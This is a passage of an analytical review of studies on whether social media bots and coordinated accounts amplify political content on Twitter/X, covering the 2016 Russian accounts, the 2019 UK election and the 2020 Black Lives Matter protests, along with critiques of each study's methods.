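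The deletion rule also treats bots that write tweets differently from bots that retweet. Because Twitter's records link every retweet to the original tweet, disconnecting a bot that wrote a tweet deletes every retweet of that tweet, even those by people who would have found the same article elsewhere. Disconnecting a bot that retweeted someone else deletes only the bot's own retweet. The analysis therefore probably overstates the effect of bots that post links and understates the effect of bots that retweet, which are the main subject of the debate over amplification.

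Shao and colleagues also found that likely bots were especially common among the accounts that shared an article in the first few seconds after it appeared on Twitter. They suggest that this early sharing helps articles go viral. But they looked only at the 1,000 most viral stories, so they couldn't check whether stories with early bots spread more widely than stories without them. An account that automatically posts every headline from a website will be among the first to share its articles whether or not they go viral.

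Second, human sharing rose faster than bot sharing as articles became more popular, which the researchers call a signature of amplification. They didn't find this for articles from fact-checking sites. Automatic accounts that post everything a site publishes could produce the same pattern without influencing anyone. If there are 20 such accounts, a dull article gets 20 bot tweets and five human ones, while a sensational one gets 20 bot tweets and 5,000 human ones.

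Shao and colleagues say their findings don't contradict those of Vosoughi and his co-authors, who studied a small set of fact-checked stories and did not consider bots that reshare links first posted by people. That seems fair, since Vosoughi's team asked whether bots explain why falsehoods spread better than the truth, while Shao's asked whether bots help a certain kind of website. Neither team could observe what people would have shared without bots.

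### Who saw the Russian accounts in 2016

A post's reach is the number of people who see it, and most of them never retweet it. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, got closer to measuring reach by starting with the audience. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans several times during the 2016 campaign who agreed to share their Twitter account names. The researchers listed the accounts each person followed and collected the 1.2 billion posts and retweets those accounts made in the eight months before the election. They then searched these for posts by accounts that Twitter had tied to foreign influence campaigns.

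Of the respondents, 63% could have seen at least one post from the Russian accounts, which would mean about 32 million Americans. But exposure was very uneven, with 1% of respondents accounting for 70% of it and 10% for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent could have seen none from the Russian accounts.

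Most of these posts reached respondents through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed. By election day, retweets made up 75% to 80% of the exposure. This is direct evidence that retweeting extended the Russian accounts' reach well beyond their own followers. It doesn't show how much automated retweets contributed, because the study didn't separate bots from people among the accounts that retweeted the posts. Many of the agency's best-known accounts were also personas run by people, not bots.

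The audience mostly needed little persuading. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as much exposure as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues compared each person's views before and near the end of the campaign on eight issues, such as the border wall, and on general ideology. They also measured how far apart people thought the two candidates were. More exposure was not associated with any meaningful change. For 17 of these 18 outcomes, the data were precise enough to rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

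The result for votes was similar. Compared with no exposure, the actual exposure was estimated to have lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a drop of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. An effect near the top of that range could matter in a very close state, but it would be much smaller across the whole electorate because only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter.

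The researchers caution that this isn't a causal estimate, because people choose whom to follow. They also counted every post that could have appeared in someone's feed, and people read only some of these. Still, the study makes large effects on the opinions of ordinary users look unlikely, although the Russian accounts did reach many people at least occasionally.

Studies that infer influence from posts alone can reach much stronger conclusions. *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (Piras, Rahmoun and Zheleva, 2026) isn't about bots, but it estimates how much more likely X users were to express a political view if someone they had previously retweeted had already expressed it. The estimated increase is about 22 percentage points for pro-European views and 52 for pro-Russian ones.

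People tend to retweet those they already agree with, so this method has to separate influence from existing agreement. Piras and colleagues used the wording and emotional tone of earlier posts as proxies for people's opinions, and they acknowledge that this may not remove all the bias. They also had no record of which posts people saw. The pro-Russian estimate rests on only 21 tweets by exposed users, and the researchers advise caution about it. A 22-point effect from one or more earlier posts is hard to reconcile with the near-zero results for Russian accounts in 2016. It seems more likely that the estimate still reflects some existing agreement between users.

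Retweet records also miss people who read a bot's posts because they follow it. In *Characterizing the role of bots' in polarized stance on social media*, Aldayel and Magdy (2022) studied more than 4,000 Twitter users and looked for bots among the accounts whose connections to them best predicted the users' opinions on seven topics. Bots mattered far less than famous and influential accounts. When bots did help predict opinions, it was more often because people followed them than because people retweeted, mentioned or replied to them. People tend to follow accounts they already agree with, so this doesn't show that the bots changed anyone's mind.

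### From single bots to coordinated accounts

Many researchers now look for accounts that act together rather than judging whether each one is automated, because newer bots are hard to recognise and a campaign needs many accounts to have much reach. The two approaches also find different accounts. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* cites studies that found little or no correlation between coordination and automation.

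That paper covers the British general election of December 2019. The researchers listed the tweets that each very active account had retweeted, gave less weight to popular tweets, and compared the lists. They classed accounts in the most similar 1% of pairs as coordinated, so two strangers who both retweeted the same obscure campaigner all month could be included. They selected 49,331 tweets that coordinated accounts had retweeted but not written, and rebuilt the cascades from follower lists. Only 1,192 of the 205,277 retweeters were coordinated.

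Coordinated accounts retweeted after an average of 259 minutes, compared with 354 for the others, and sat closer to the author in the reconstructed trees. They also drew slightly more direct retweets, averaging 0.61 against 0.53. The paper reports this difference in retweets as statistically significant, but the test compared 50,000 averages resampled from the same data, and with so many, almost any gap would count as significant. The coordinated accounts' average varied by about 0.12 between resamples, more than the gap of 0.08. The gap could therefore easily be due to chance, although the difference in speed is far larger than this kind of noise.

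The researchers also deleted the coordinated accounts and everything that descended from them, the harsher of the two deletion rules. The results varied widely. In one cascade of 911 accounts, 82% of the ordinary users descended from coordinated accounts. In another, 16 of the 20 accounts were coordinated and no ordinary users descended from them. The paper found no sign of an effective strategy for placing the accounts, and coordinated accounts made up a larger share of small cascades than of big ones. By design, every cascade in the sample included a coordinated account, so the sample can't show how far similar tweets spread without one.

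The paper's best-known finding is a saturation point, where links between coordinated and ordinary accounts level off at about half of all links as the coordinated share of a cascade grows. The researchers conclude that adding more coordinated accounts beyond this point brings no further benefit. Much of this pattern could be simple arithmetic, because a group that makes up most of a cascade has few outsiders left to reach. If a share x of accounts is coordinated and accounts link up at random, the share of mixed links is 2x(1 − x), which peaks at one half when x is one half.

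#### Comparing coordinated accounts with the best possible placement

Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, analyzed the same 49,331 cascades again, using a better measure of influence. They counted the ordinary users who retweeted directly from coordinated accounts. Raw counts are hard to compare, since three users might be a lot in a small cascade and very few in a large one. So they divided each count by the highest count that the same number of coordinated accounts could have reached from any positions in the same tree.

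Because trying every placement would take far too long, their program starts with the accounts that nobody retweeted and works back towards the author. At each account, it records the best result for the branch below for each possible number of coordinated accounts in the branch, both if the account itself is coordinated and if it isn't. It then combines the branches. Its running time grows in proportion to $nk^2$, for n accounts of which k are coordinated, whereas an earlier exact method could take exponentially longer.

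The researchers ran this comparison on 4,116 cascades, excluding those with fewer than 15 accounts, those with no coordinated accounts and a few very large ones. The ratio was high mainly in small cascades with few coordinated accounts. In larger ones it quickly fell to around 0.1, meaning the coordinated accounts directly reached about a tenth of the ordinary users they could have reached from the best positions.

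The benchmark is probably too demanding for this result to be strong evidence of weak influence. The best placement can include the author's position, but the earlier study left out tweets that coordinated accounts wrote. Suppose ten of the author's followers retweet a tweet directly, and three more retweets come through one of them, the only coordinated account. That account reached three ordinary users, more than any other retweeter did, but its ratio is only 0.3 because the best position, the author's, reaches ten. Most retweeters in the British data were linked directly to the author, so this problem probably affects most of the cascades. Repeating the calculation with the author's position excluded from the possible placements would show how well the accounts did as retweeters.

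To study state-backed campaigns, Di Marco and colleagues used lists of accounts that the platform had identified and removed, along with ordinary accounts that had used the same hashtags at similar times. They had no cascades for these campaigns, so they combined each campaign's retweets into one network and simulated the spread of a message. All the campaign's accounts started with the message, and each account that received it had one chance to pass it to each of its retweeters in the real data, with a probability of 0.3. For comparison, they started the message from the same number of highly central accounts and from random ones.

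Results varied widely across the 16 networks that had at least 500 accounts. The campaign accounts beat the highly central accounts in most of the Iranian networks and in Ecuador's, and did well in Cuba's. They generally did worse in the Russian, Chinese and Thai networks. The number of campaign accounts didn't explain the differences (r = 0.14, p = 0.61). The three kinds of starting account ranked much the same when the researchers changed the probability of passing the message on.

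The central accounts are a weak benchmark because they often share an audience, so a group of them may reach the same people repeatedly. The data were also collected around the campaign accounts, which may make those accounts look more central than they were on Twitter as a whole. The simulation gives every link the same chance of carrying a message, regardless of the message's content. The researchers describe the results as estimates of how far messages could spread, rather than measurements of actual spread. The findings do make it risky to generalise from one campaign to another, because position in the network seems to vary so much.

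### People who retweet like bots

People can retweet heavily and selectively without software. In *How Influencers and Multipliers Drive Polarization and Issue Alignment on Twitter/X*, Pournaki, Gaisbauer and Olbrich (2025) collected 19.1 million tweets on trending topics in Germany between March 2021 and July 2023. They compared the 1,000 most retweeted users ("influencers") with the 1,000 users who retweeted others the most ("multipliers") and found little overlap between the two groups.

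Influencers were mainly politicians, journalists, activists and media outlets. Most multipliers were not public figures, though they had more followers than the average user. They took part in more topics than influencers and kept more consistently to one political camp. For example, some right-wing influencers disagreed with their camp about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but such disagreement was less common among multipliers. Someone who follows a multiplier therefore sees a more uniform set of opinions than they would by following the influencers who wrote the posts.

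The researchers found few signs that the multipliers were fake. Only 6% had been suspended by November 2024, no more than three had joined on the same day, and only four of the 1,000 had a strongly suspicious daily pattern of activity. Most were probably people, although a careful operator could pass all these checks. Some multipliers may also have coordinated with each other, since influencers in both camps had advised their followers to follow lists made up mostly of multipliers.

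Studies that define bots by their behaviour could mistake multipliers for bots. Rossetti and Zaman's method, which they used on the impeachment tweets, flags accounts that retweet others a great deal, and could well include many multipliers. If multipliers do widen the reach of political posts, researchers could credit bots with amplification that came from enthusiasts, and banning automation would do little to reduce it. Pournaki and colleagues didn't measure how many people saw the posts with and without the multipliers, so their description of multipliers as amplifiers remains a reasonable guess.

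### Reach through ranking algorithms

Bot retweets may also lead a platform's feed algorithm to show a post to strangers. Pournaki and colleagues suggest that multipliers benefit from this, and cite Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), who found that retweets play a significant role in algorithmic amplification on Twitter. This may be the most plausible way for bots without human followers to widen a post's reach.

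Retweet data can't confirm that bot retweets widen a post's reach through Twitter's recommendations, because they don't record what the algorithm showed to whom. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* aimed to assess how well coordinated accounts deceive feed algorithms, but measured only retweets. If coordinated retweeting had pushed a tweet into Twitter's trends, people who found it there and retweeted it without following any earlier retweeter would be disconnected from the reconstructed tree, and the coordinated accounts would get no credit for those people's retweets. The low ratios for the British cascades are therefore compatible with either a large effect through recommendations or none.

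The survey of American voters has a similar gap. It covered only posts from accounts that people followed, so it left out posts that Twitter recommended from other accounts.

When ranking posts, a platform can ignore retweets from accounts it suspects are automated, in which case even a thousand bots would not raise a post's ranking. Outsiders generally can't tell which accounts a platform ignores. The platform could measure the effect of suspected bots fairly easily by running its ranking program twice on the same evening's posts, once with their retweets and once without, and counting how many feeds each post appears in. This would measure the first step of amplification without an experiment on users, but it would miss any later sharing by people whose feeds gained or lost a post.

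### Effects on the ties between activists

Bots could also affect politics without widening anyone's audience. Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, asked whether contact with bots weakens the connections between people in a protest movement. They studied accounts at the core of the Black Lives Matter discussion on Twitter on 7 and 8 June 2020, soon after police killed George Floyd, and looked at the same accounts again in early September.

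The researchers measured cohesion in two ways. For 3,291 individuals, they calculated how many of each person's human contacts had retweeted or quoted one another. For more than 600 small communities, they calculated what share of the possible links between human members existed. By both measures, groups with more links to likely bots in June had lost more cohesion by September. The pattern was strongest among the movement's supporters.

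The researchers suggest that bots add noise that makes talking to other people less rewarding, but they didn't observe this. Accounts heavily involved in the June protest probably had both more contact with likely bots and more ties to lose once attention faded. The statistical models adjust for each group's cohesion in May, before the protests, but not for its cohesion at the June peak, from which the loss is measured. In one version of the individual-level model, which accounts for overlap between people's contacts, more contact with likely bots was associated with a loss of cohesion among supporters but a gain among everyone else. This difference is hard to explain if bots simply weaken human ties.

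The bot labels may also be wrong. The study rated 55% of the core accounts as bots, even though it required Botometer and a second classifier to agree. If many of these accounts were busy activists, some of the apparent contact with bots was contact between people, and some of the human ties that seemed lost may have survived through accounts the study didn't count as human.
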